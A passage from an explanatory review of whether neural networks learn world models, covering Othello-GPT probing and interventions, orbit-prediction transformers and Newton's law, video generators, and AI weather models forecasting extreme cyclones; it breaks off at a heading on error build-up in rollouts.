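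The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by each model's routes. Their algorithm started with the real intersections and added a false street only when no real street fit a generated route. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets that ran east but were labelled northwest, and streets that would have to pass over others. To test whether a model with a correct map could produce this through occasional mistakes, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one, which suggests that the model's errors were not just occasional mistakes.

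The compression check is strict, because a single disagreement among 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure. The score also depends on the cut-off. Lowering it to one in a million raised the random-walk model's compression score to 99 percent but reduced its distinction recall to 11 percent. The strongest evidence comes from varying how far ahead the check extends. At the usual cut-off, the random-walk model scored 100 percent on compression when the check covered one turn and 50 percent when it covered whole routes.

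Language models of the time showed a similar gap. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle whose clues fixed the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other, which gave it a compression score of 0.21.

### Finding the board in Othello-GPT

Othello is a cleaner test because its state is a board position, which researchers can look for inside the network. Two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must enclose at least one opposing disc in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between itself and another disc of the same player, and all enclosed discs flip to that player's colour. A list of the moves shows which squares are occupied, but working out the colours requires tracking the flips.

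In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the list of moves, with one token for each of the 60 playable squares, so it had to learn even which squares are neighbours. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To test whether it had memorised games, they trained another copy without any of the games that open at C5, one of the four possible first moves, and the error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

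As with the lift, predicting legal moves doesn't by itself show that the network keeps track of the state. The researchers therefore trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 percent of squares, while a nonlinear probe, a small network with one hidden layer, was wrong on 1.7 percent.

The researchers first tested whether the nonlinear probe could be reading the list of moves from the activations and playing out the game itself. They trained the same kind of probe on an untrained network, whose activations also preserve some information about the moves. That probe was wrong on 26 percent of squares, so it could not compute the board from such information alone.

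Interventions give stronger evidence that the network uses the board encoded in its activations. The researchers chose a disc, changed the activations until the probe read the opposite colour, and let the network continue. Its predictions changed to fit the altered board, though they should have stayed the same if the network didn't use the board. Across 1,000 boards, the new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per board, counting both missed legal moves and predicted illegal ones. The original predictions, scored against the altered boards, averaged 2.68.

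The researchers then repeated this with 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the network averaged 0.06 errors. It can't have learned the legal moves for these boards from examples, so it must be able to work them out from a representation of the board.

The intervention had to change several layers in turn, because later layers partly restored the original board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg compare the activations to scratch paper on which several layers build up the board while others already use it. Changing one layer may therefore not be enough to control the output.

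These experiments replace the board represented inside the network, so they test how the network gets from the board to the legal moves, but not how it works out the board from the past moves, which requires flipping discs.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes work on the same network if they read whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black or white. The network predicts both players' moves under the same rule, so representing a disc as "mine" or "theirs" is more convenient.

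The earlier linear probes failed because a disc's color depends on the product of two variables, and a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let c be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m × c = 1 and white when m × c = −1. No weighted sum of m and c equals their product in all four cases, but a nonlinear probe can compute the product.

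The sceptic was therefore partly right, since the nonlinear probe probably did this small calculation itself. But it didn't have to work out the flips, because a linear probe can read each disc's owner directly. Adding one fixed vector to the activations can also change a disc's owner, which makes interventions simpler.

Even a linear probe may get much of its accuracy from information that has nothing to do with flips. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared the probes with a baseline that records who played on each square and how many moves ago, but never flips a disc. This baseline correctly labelled 81 percent of squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty", while a linear probe on Othello-GPT reached 98.6 percent, which is strong evidence that the network computes flips. For black and white, a linear probe reached only 74.5 percent, below the baseline's 80 percent, so its accuracy there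 is no evidence of flip computation.

### Random games and tournament games

Li, Hopkins and colleagues had also trained a copy of the network on tournament games. Its top move was illegal about 5 percent of the time, and a nonlinear probe read the board with an error rate of 9.4 percent. Vafa, Chen and colleagues found a much larger difference between the two networks in their own tests. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall, while the tournament network scored 0.00 and 0.27. When the researchers replaced 10 percent of moves with other legal ones, 97 percent of the random-game network's games stayed legal to the end, compared with 5 percent of the tournament network's.

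Random play reaches many unusual boards, often by several routes, so a network trained on it gains more from tracking the state. Strong players avoid most of these boards. But the random training set was also more than a hundred times larger, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and variety.

The checks suggest that the random-game network comes close to recovering the game. The inductive-bias probe, covered in the next section, gives a less favourable picture of what Othello models transfer between tasks.

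### Many small rules

In 2024, researchers traced how the random-game network computes the board and concluded that it probably combines many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule covers the adjacent squares A4 to D4. If someone plays at A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the network raises its estimate that the discs on B4, C4 and D4 are "theirs". The rule is often right because a player who moves at A4 has often just captured the discs next to it. It can be wrong, for example if the move captured discs in another direction, but later layers usually correct the error.

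Othello-GPT has eight layers, too few to replay a game of up to 60 moves one move at a time. It needs a shortcut of the kind described in the previous section, which could be a large set of rules that are usually right.

The researchers found similar rules for legal moves. A move is legal if, in at least one direction, an unbroken line of opposing discs would lie between the new disc and another of the player's discs. An 8×8 board has 1,036 combinations of square, direction and line length: 336 horizontal, 336 vertical and 364 diagonal. In three middle layers, neurons that were each tied to a single move detected about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also contains a more compact procedure.

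### Other models and other rules

The result is not limited to one small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven models on Othello, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1 percent of the time. This required a lot of data, since GPT-2 still had an error rate of 13.6 percent when trained on 200,000 random games.

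When the models had to generate two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the detour test, in which the original Othello-GPT usually played whole games without an illegal move. The difference may come from how Yuan and Søgaard trained or prompted their models, so the higher error rate is weak evidence that Othello models in general lose track of the board after one move.

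They also tested whether different models learn similar representations. For each pair of models, they looked for a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, and found similarities of up to 97 percent. They regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. But these models were trained on only 20,000 games, and models trained on that many random games predicted illegal next moves 24 to 38 percent of the time. The models may have been similar because they all represented something simpler than the board, such as the move number or which squares were occupied.

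In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) created variants of Othello. In NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line change colour. In DelFlank, enclosed discs disappear, and players may move next to any of their own discs. Iago has the same rules as Othello but uses different tokens for the squares. The researchers trained networks of Othello-GPT's size on equal mixtures of two games.

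The mixed networks largely used one representation of the board for both games. A vector that changed the owner of a disc in standard Othello worked almost as well in the variants with different rules. The vectors for Othello and Iago looked unrelated at first, but after a single rotation in each layer their similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random vectors. The network had evidently learned something about the board that didn't depend on which token stood for which square.

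Researchers also used Othello and NoMidFlip to study how a network handles two conflicting update rules. Many move sequences are legal in both games but lead to different boards. The researchers found a small set of components in layers 4 and 5 that determines which game's rules the network applies. The network gave standard Othello 48 percent of the probability it placed on moves legal in only one of the two games. By adjusting the components, the researchers could raise that share to 68 percent or lower it to 1 percent.

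Disabling the components had little effect on average performance, as the probability the network gave to legal moves fell only from 99.9 to 96.4 percent. But the probability it gave to moves that are legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1.15 percent.

With Othello and DelFlank, the network stopped tracking the DelFlank board on longer lists of moves that are legal in both games. A probe could still read the Othello board with about 99 percent accuracy, but the DelFlank board with only 67 percent. The same network represented DelFlank boards well in ordinary DelFlank games. But it had almost no training examples in which tracking a DelFlank board would help during what looked like a game of Othello, because a random DelFlank game soon includes a move that is illegal in standard Othello. Among 20 million training games, the researchers expected about 19,500 to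 be legal in both games up to move 5, about 19 up to move 10, and at most one beyond move 12.

Chawla and colleagues use "world model" to mean only a representation of the state. Their experiments show that a network can share this representation between games and switch between rules, but they don't show whether it computes the flips with a general procedure or with many local rules.

### Whether a list of local rules is the rule

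On an 8×8 board, a complete list of the 1,036 patterns gives the same legal moves as the rulebook's rule in every possible position, so no test of their answers on that board could tell the two apart. If having the rule means getting every case right, a network with the complete list has it.

As with the list of Go patterns in the first section, the difference between the rule and the list appears on a larger board. The rulebook's definition works for a line of any length, so it applies unchanged to a 10×10 board, where the list would need 2,256 patterns. A network that had learned only the original 1,036 would have no patterns for the longer lines. Nobody can run this test on Othello-GPT, because its 60 tokens cannot represent the moves on a larger board.

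The case for flips is weaker because the known local rules for updating the board are usually but not always right. A combination of them can still produce the correct board almost every time. Othello-GPT therefore has a world model as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define it, since their definition covers only the state and allows approximation. But there is no evidence so far that it has the recursive rule that derives each board from the one before.

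Local rules are sometimes the actual rules of a game. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a transformer that learned Sudoku and represented the grid by its rows, columns and boxes, with separate components that check the constraints. Sudoku's rules consist of such checks, since no digit may appear twice in a row, column or box. A network that correctly checks each of these 27 units has the complete rules for a 9×9 grid. In Othello, by contrast, the colour of a disc can depend on a long series of earlier flips.

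### Training a network to update its own state

Standard training does little to make a transformer keep a compact state, because attention can look up any earlier token. The activations at the latest token therefore don't have to summarise the whole past.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a second training task to encourage such a summary. Let h(t) be the vector that the transformer's last layer produces after token t. A small extra network, G, receives this vector and the next token x(t+1), and has to predict the transformer's next vector:

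h(t+1) ≈ G(h(t), x(t+1))

This has the same form as the state update in the first section, with the token as the action. The two networks train together, so the transformer's loss is lower if its vectors follow a consistent update rule. After training, the transformer can run without G. MuZero, a game-playing program covered in a later section, also learns to update an internal state.

The paper proves that if the next-token predictions and the predictions of G are both exact, h(t) contains everything about the past that helps predict the future. This is because h(t) determines the probabilities for the next token, and G combines h(t) with that token to produce h(t+1). Repeating these two steps gives the probabilities for the rest of the sequence without using any earlier token.

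Of the two checks, the theorem guarantees distinction but not compression. A vector that recorded the complete history would also satisfy the theorem, even though it would differ for two routes to the same intersection. Any improvement in compression must therefore come from the vector's limited size and from simple updates being easier for a small network to learn.

Teoh and colleagues tested the method on the random walks through Manhattan. They trained all their models for six passes through the data, rather than the one pass used originally, because performance was still improving after the first.

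| Training | Compression | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only, original study | 0.50 | 74% |
| Next token only, six passes | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several tokens ahead | 0.64 | 95% |
| Next token and next vector | 0.71 | 95% |
| True street map | 1.00 | 100% |

Longer training probably explains much of the improvement over the original study. Predicting the next vector improved compression further, but predicting several tokens ahead worked just as well for detours. The reconstructed map still had false streets, but there were fewer of them, and most affected only small areas.

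The method helped more on some other tasks. In Countdown, a puzzle where players combine given numbers to reach a target, it raised accuracy from 33 percent to as much as 59 percent. The benefit for ordinary language was small. Among models with 1.3 billion parameters, the best version averaged 59.2 percent on a set of standard tests, compared with 58.8 percent for next-token training.

### Whether better prediction leads to better action

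A model that predicts the consequences of its actions more accurately should be able to choose better actions. Several recent methods train language-model agents by rewarding them for correctly predicting what they will observe next. The agents often do better afterwards, but the improvement could come from the extra training rather than from what they learned about the environment.

In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) distinguished between the two explanations. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, in ALFWorld, where an agent does household tasks by typing commands. They rewarded one copy for predicting the true next observation. They rewarded another for wrong predictions, by replacing the true observations with ones from unrelated moments, and a third at random.

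| Reward for | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Tasks solved within 64 attempts | The same, without a list of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46% | 11% | 56% | 1% |
| True observations | 57% | 37% | 84% | 53% |
| Unrelated observations | 27% | 35% | 83% | 71% |
| Nothing (random) | 53% | 30% | 87% | 74% |

Training on unrelated observations made the predictions much worse but produced almost the same success rate as training on true ones. Correct information helped somewhat when the agent had only one attempt and could choose from a list of possible actions. When the agent had to write its own commands, the copy trained on correct information solved the fewest tasks of the three trained copies. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, all copies had very low success rates, but the copy trained with random rewards again solved more tasks than the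 one trained on true observations.

The extra training changed the agents' behaviour in ways that didn't depend on correct predictions. All three trained copies considered alternative actions more often and spent less time repeating the same steps. An agent's improvement after prediction training therefore doesn't by itself show that it has learned a better world model.

A 2025 experiment with Rubik's cubes by Gupta and colleagues, which Che and colleagues cite, suggests the opposite. Training a model to predict the cube's state made that state easier to read from the model's activations, and models with more readable states gained more from later training on solving the cube. The difference may come from the tasks. Choosing a good turn of a Rubik's cube depends on the exact positions of its pieces, but the untrained agent in ALFWorld failed to carry out any action on 63 percent of its steps,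 even with a list to choose from, so it could improve a great deal just by giving valid commands.

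## Physics: predicting motion without the law behind it

In physics, too, different rules can fit all the data. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give the example of a body circling a fixed centre. The pull could be gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance, or a spring-like force, which grows in proportion to the distance. In units where both laws give an acceleration of 1 at a distance of 1, a body that starts there with a sideways speed of 1 follows the same circle at the same speed under either law. Even a perfect recording of unlimited length therefore can't show which law applies. Releasing the body from rest at a distance of 2 would distinguish them, because the initial acceleration is 1/4 under gravity and 2 under the spring law.

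Under gravity the sun lies at one focus of each elliptical orbit, while under the spring law it would lie at the centre. A network trained on a variety of orbits therefore has enough evidence to reject the spring law. It may still not learn gravity, because it can predict the planets' motion as Kepler did, by working out which ellipse each one follows.

### A transformer for simulated solar systems

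To find out what a network learns from orbits, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each. The stars had between half and five times the mass of the sun. The researchers left out the pull between planets because planets barely affect one another. They turned each system into a sequence of 1,000 observations, listing the position of every body, then every position one interval later, and so on. The interval was a week in half of the sequences and six months in the rest, and a token at the start indicated which. The sequences contained no velocities or masses.

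The researchers divided each axis, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU), into 7,000 bins and recorded each position as two bin numbers. One AU is the distance from Earth to the sun, so a bin is about 2 million kilometres wide, and Earth travels a little over eight bin widths in a week. A transformer with 109 million parameters then learned to predict the next position.

The model's forecasts for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Their mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead, than that of a baseline that keeps each planet at its last position.

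### The inductive-bias probe

The inductive-bias probe is the transfer test from the first section. Researchers fine-tune a network (train it further) on a few examples of a new task whose answers depend only on the state. Many functions of the state would fit those few examples, so other inputs have no single correct answer. The probe therefore compares the network's answers to pairs of inputs across many random tasks.

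If the states are countable and every answer is 0 or 1, two scores are enough. Let φ(x) be the state that input x leads to, and let m_D(x) be the network's answer to x after fine-tuning on a small dataset D. P is the probability over random datasets and pairs of inputs.

R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

R-IB measures whether the network makes similar predictions for inputs that share a state, and D-IB measures whether its predictions differ when the states differ. The scores resemble the compression and distinction checks in the previous section, but they test what a network learns from further training rather than the moves it generates.

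Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to Othello and to a lattice. The lattice is the lift from the previous section, with up to five floors and an extra token for staying on the same floor. In each case they assigned a random 0 or 1 to every state, then fine-tuned 100 copies of a network on 100 examples each. They rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The table gives the results for the five-floor lattice and for Othello.

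| Network before fine-tuning | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random weights | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The networks trained on moves almost never predicted an illegal one, but their scores were well below 1. On the lattice, scores fell as the number of floors rose, and the transformer did worse than all four recurrent or similar designs. In Othello, training on moves left the transformer's R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB.

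When the networks failed to distinguish two states, the states often allowed the same moves. For the Othello transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for other pairs. We would expect this difference if training on legal moves does little to make a network distinguish boards that share them.

However, the Othello scores may exaggerate the problem. The labels are random, so two boards that differ by a single disc get unrelated labels. A network that represents each square separately will tend to give similar boards similar answers, which lowers D-IB even if the network represents every board perfectly. Boards with the same legal moves are probably also more alike in other ways, which could explain part of the difference between 0.46 and 0.63.

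Training on moves helped a lot on more natural tasks. In identifying which colour had more discs, the transformer trained on moves reached 96 percent accuracy, versus 75 percent for one that started from random weights. Networks with better probe scores also tended to do better on such tasks, so the probe does measure something useful.

### Forces that don't follow Newton's law

The state of an orbiting planet is continuous, so for orbits the probe measures how far apart two answers are. Vafa and colleagues created 100 small datasets whose answers were linear functions of the state and fine-tuned a copy of the orbit network on each. For every pair of inputs, they calculated

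I(x, x′) = − average over D of ( m_D(x) − m_D(x′) )²

They calculated the same quantity for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. If the network extrapolated from the state, the two values would match. But its outputs were often similar for orbits in very different states and different for orbits in nearly the same state.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force between a planet and its star, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. They used the eight planets of our solar system and gave the network the true force at 1 percent of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. An oracle that copied the forces from the two most similar labelled states did well, so the labelled examples were enough for a learner with access to the state.

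The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To see what law its predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of the predictions. Its formulas could include the masses and the distance, along with addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals.

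| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't even include the distance. For the oracle's predictions, the same search found Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But they drew all five samples at random from the predictions of one fine-tuned network. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if no short formula fits well, small differences between samples can change which one it selects. The results are good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that the network contains several different laws.

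The search still didn't recover Newton's law when the researchers simplified the setting by training a network only on pairs of bodies with similar masses. It returned m₁/exp(r), which at least falls with distance. They also gave three leading language models of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's positions and 10 of 450 force values without explaining what the values were. The models can state Newton's law, but most of their estimates for the remaining points were poor. Much stronger models have since replaced these three.

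### Whether fine-tuning erases the physics

A network may fail after fine-tuning because it never represented the force, or because fine-tuning destroyed the representation. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They repeated the orbit experiment, but also trained a linear probe to read the force from the original network without changing its weights. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the probe's readings correlated with the true force at 0.91. A linear probe on the raw input reached only 0.45, so the network had made the force much easier to read linearly. After full fine-tuning, the network's own predictions correlated with the true force at 0.05.

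The fine-tuning data may explain the collapse. The original training data included stars of many masses, but every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass. As the network adapted to this narrow set, speed and distance became harder to read from the neurons that changed most, while mass remained readable.

Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more in training than it did. Internò and colleagues studied networks that predicted simulated supernovae badly. As one would expect, a linear probe for the energy was off by about 140 percent on average, but full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18 percent, evidently because the networks learned about energy during the test.

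The probe's force estimates were still off by 24.5 percent on average, and a formula fitted to them contained 1/r² plus a leftover term. A probe also can't show that the network uses the force to make its predictions. The two findings are compatible. The orbit network seems to contain a rough version of the force, but it doesn't use it when it learns a new task from a few examples.

### Bins, noise and the number of past positions

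*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to how the orbit network was set up. Each of the 7,000 bins starts training with its own random vector, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, the best linear fit for predicting a bin's position from its vector had an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit drawn from these predictions appeared as four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, a network can't compute the distances it needs to calculate gravity.

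In small experiments with sine waves, the quality of the map depended on the number of training tokens, D, and the number of bins, V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. However, Internò and colleagues could read the force fairly well from a later layer of a similar network. Later layers must therefore partly make up for the bad vectors, so the poor map can't be the whole explanation.

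Liu and colleagues then replaced the bins with continuous coordinates, which give nearby places similar numbers. This made long forecasts unstable, for reasons the next section explains, and some predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, the network predicted better with continuous coordinates than with bins at every size of training set. Without noise, bins could work better when there was a lot of data, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had found bins better.

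Given up to 100 past positions, the improved network still modeled orbits more as Kepler did, by fitting ellipses, than as Newton did, by calculating forces. Linear probes recovered the ellipse's dimensions and orientation from the network with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues limited the input to two positions, the R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

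### Why two positions are enough

Let r(t) be the planet's position relative to the sun at time t, as a vector, and |r(t)| its distance. Over a short interval Δ, the planet's acceleration is approximately

( r(t+Δ) − 2r(t) + r(t−Δ) ) / Δ²

Newton's laws say that the acceleration equals −GM r(t)/|r(t)|³, where M is the mass of the sun and G is the gravitational constant. Setting the two equal and solving for the next position gives

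r(t+Δ) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−Δ) − GMΔ² r(t)/|r(t)|³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull. Two positions suffice because they determine the planet's position and velocity. Applying the formula to each new pair of positions gives the next point in the orbit.

Liu and colleagues used GM = 1 and Δ = 0.2. Suppose a planet in a circular orbit of radius 1 had its last two positions at (0.9801, −0.1987) and (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.0199, 0.1987). Gravity subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.9799, 0.1987), close to the true position of (0.9801, 0.1987). The approximation is worse near the sun, where the force changes quickly within one step.

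The formula also explains why the probe recovered the force so easily. The rest of the formula is a weighted sum of the inputs, so a network that predicts accurately from two positions has to compute something very close to the force.

Limiting the input to two positions builds in part of the answer, because it makes the next position depend only on the current position and velocity. That was a major insight of Newtonian mechanics. Using the same GM for every orbit also means the network doesn't need to infer the star's mass. But the design doesn't specify that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so the network learned that from the data.

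The same restriction would not have worked on the data of Vafa and colleagues. Their stars vary in mass, so a network would need at least a third position to estimate the strength of a star's pull. Rounding positions to bins causes a bigger problem. In a week, the sun's gravity pulls Earth off a straight path by about 0.0145 AU, roughly the width of one bin, and rounding three positions can distort an estimate of that shift by up to two bins. For more distant planets, the shift is smaller. A network has to combine many observations to forecast precisely from such data, and fitting an ellipse is a good way to do that.

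Even with continuous coordinates, the networks with longer inputs made smaller errors in long forecasts because the ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Training only for accurate prediction can therefore favour Kepler's solution over Newton's.

### Building in more physics

Other methods supply more of the law in advance.

| Method | What people supply | What the method has to find |
|---|---|---|
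| Transformer with 7,000 bins | The positions | A way to predict them |
| Transformer with two continuous positions | Also that two positions suffice | How the force depends on position |
| Symbolic regression on a network with built-in mechanics | Newton's laws of motion | A formula for the force |
| Hamiltonian network | How energy determines motion | The energy function |
| Physics-informed network | The equation of motion | A solution, or unknown constants |

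Symbolic regression can recover the law of gravity from a neural network if the network starts with enough structure. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the motions of real planets and moons, then used symbolic regression to extract Newton's formula for gravity from it. But the network had Newton's laws of motion built in, including the relation between force and acceleration, so it only had to find how the force depends on mass and distance.

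A physics-informed network's loss includes an extra term that penalises violations of a given equation. This helps solve the equation, but someone has to know it already.

A Hamiltonian network learns a single function H(q, p), the energy of a system with position q and momentum p, and calculates the motion from it by Hamilton's equations:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

For a weight on a spring, in suitable units, H is q²/2 + p²/2. The equations then give dq/dt = p, so the weight moves in the direction of its momentum, and dp/dt = −q, so the spring pulls it back towards the middle. The energy stays constant, because its rate of change is

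dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

The structure keeps the learned energy H constant even if H is the wrong function, apart from small errors from computing the motion in finite steps. Training still has to make H match the real energy.

Looser guidance gives no such guarantee. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) trained a network to learn a conserved quantity from recorded motion, but used it only to steer a separate model that generated the next states. The generated motion did not reliably conserve energy.

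In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins and the usual training to predict the next position, but also trained the network to report each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant throughout an orbit. Its forecasts improved, although it didn't use the reported value to make them. The researchers warn that a model can get better at reporting a physical quantity without making better long forecasts.

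In a second set of experiments, Christou and colleagues predicted the motion of pendulums and springs from two images. One version of their model learned an energy function and computed the motion from it. Its average error for a simple pendulum over 400 steps was 0.22 radians, compared with 0.88 for a version without built-in mechanics. Part of this gain may have come from extra training data on acceleration. In comparisons that controlled for this, the benefit of the energy function depended on the system and the measure. Christou and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Gruver and colleagues that found that predicting accelerations and choosing good coordinates can explain apparent advantages of Hamiltonian networks.

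### Video generators outside their training range

Video generators have to learn motion from pixels. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue et al., 2024) tested whether they learn physical laws, using simulated videos of simple objects. In the easiest case, a ball moves at constant speed, so the recursive rule is to shift it by the same distance in every frame. The models received three frames, enough to determine the speed, and generated the rest.

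For speeds and sizes within the training range, the largest model's average velocity error was 0.012, close to the 0.010 error from measuring speed in the true videos. Outside that range, the error was 0.427, and neither a hundred times more data nor a larger model reliably reduced it.

The models seemed to copy the most similar training example. A model trained only on slow and fast balls often made a medium-speed ball speed up or slow down until it resembled one of the two. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a red square into a ball. Models trained on this pairing or its opposite changed the object's shape in all 1,400 tests of unfamiliar combinations. Colour had the most influence on which example a model copied, followed by size, speed and shape.

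The models did better on cases that fell between their training examples than on cases outside that range. As Kang and colleagues narrowed the gap between the slow and fast balls in the training data, the models began to predict the missing speeds correctly. They could also handle new combinations of familiar objects. In scenes with four objects drawn from eight types, the share of videos that people judged physically implausible fell from 67 to 10 percent when the number of combinations in training rose from 6 to 60. The larger set also contained ten times as many videos, so variety alone may not explain the improvement.

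Kang and colleagues' models were small and trained from scratch. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) reports that Google's Veo 3 produced a realistic video of a basketball bouncing downstairs, including the way the ball deforms. But bouncing balls are common in online video, so a model could produce this clip by imitation. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that current generators capture patterns that correlate with physical behaviour without enforcing physical laws.

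*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) tested six video models trained only to predict pixels, with more favourable results. Given two seconds of preceding video, five of them reproduced the laws at all three levels of the test, including a softening effect that barely appeared in the training data. The paper also points out that a wrong video doesn't prove that the model lacks the law. For example, a model with the right update rule will still generate the wrong motion if it misjudges the starting speed. That explanation is less convincing for the models of Kang and colleagues, which reproduced familiar speeds almost perfectly from only three frames.

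### Weather models trained without the strongest cyclones

Weather forecasting offers a test on real data. FourCastNet, a neural network, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats this step for longer forecasts. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained 25 copies of it on weather records from 1979 to 2015. Some copies received all the data. For others, they removed every moment when air pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics, which excluded roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5. For a control group, they removed the same amount of data but kept the strong cyclones.

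The researchers then had the copies forecast 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hectopascals. The control group and the copies trained on all the data forecast the storms' growth fairly well but underestimated their strength. The copies trained without strong cyclones usually predicted that a storm would stop intensifying at around 980 hectopascals. If the forecast began when a storm was already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. Standard accuracy scores did not reveal this problem. All three groups were about equally good at forecasting ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strong ones.

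The training data for these copies still included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hectopascals. But those storms get their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour, and pressure and wind are related differently in the two. The same basic laws govern both kinds of storm, so a model that had learned those laws could in principle have used one kind to predict the other.

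The network did generalise from one ocean to another. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, copies of the network trained on the remaining data could still forecast Category 5 storms in that ocean to some extent. For 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, they did about as well as copies trained on all the data. The researchers found this surprising because the input implicitly includes location, so a network could have learned separate patterns for each ocean. The patterns it learned for strong cyclones must have been at least partly independent of location, even though it could not extrapolate from weak cyclones to strong ones.

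Sun and colleagues tested only one network and one kind of extreme weather. They expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness, because these also learn to predict the next state from data without built-in physics.

The researchers also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a known physical relation. At some height above the surface of a tropical cyclone, the inward push of the pressure nearly balances the outward effects of the circling motion and the Earth's rotation:

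g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here r is the distance from the centre, V the speed of the circling wind, Z the height at which the air has a given pressure, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f a measure of the Earth's rotation at that latitude. The historical data satisfied this balance of forces, but the forecasts violated it within about 200 kilometres of the centre. The copies trained on all the data forecast the growth of the strongest storms fairly well, yet they violated the balance there about as much as the copies trained without strong cyclones.

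## What happens when a learned step is repeated

FourCastNet takes 40 six-hour steps to forecast the weather ten days ahead, and each step starts from the output of the one before. Such a prediction is called a rollout. The true rule can in principle run forever, because every state it produces is a correct input for the next step. A learned rule produces slightly wrong states, and each further step adds a new error and enlarges or shrinks the old one.

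### How errors build up

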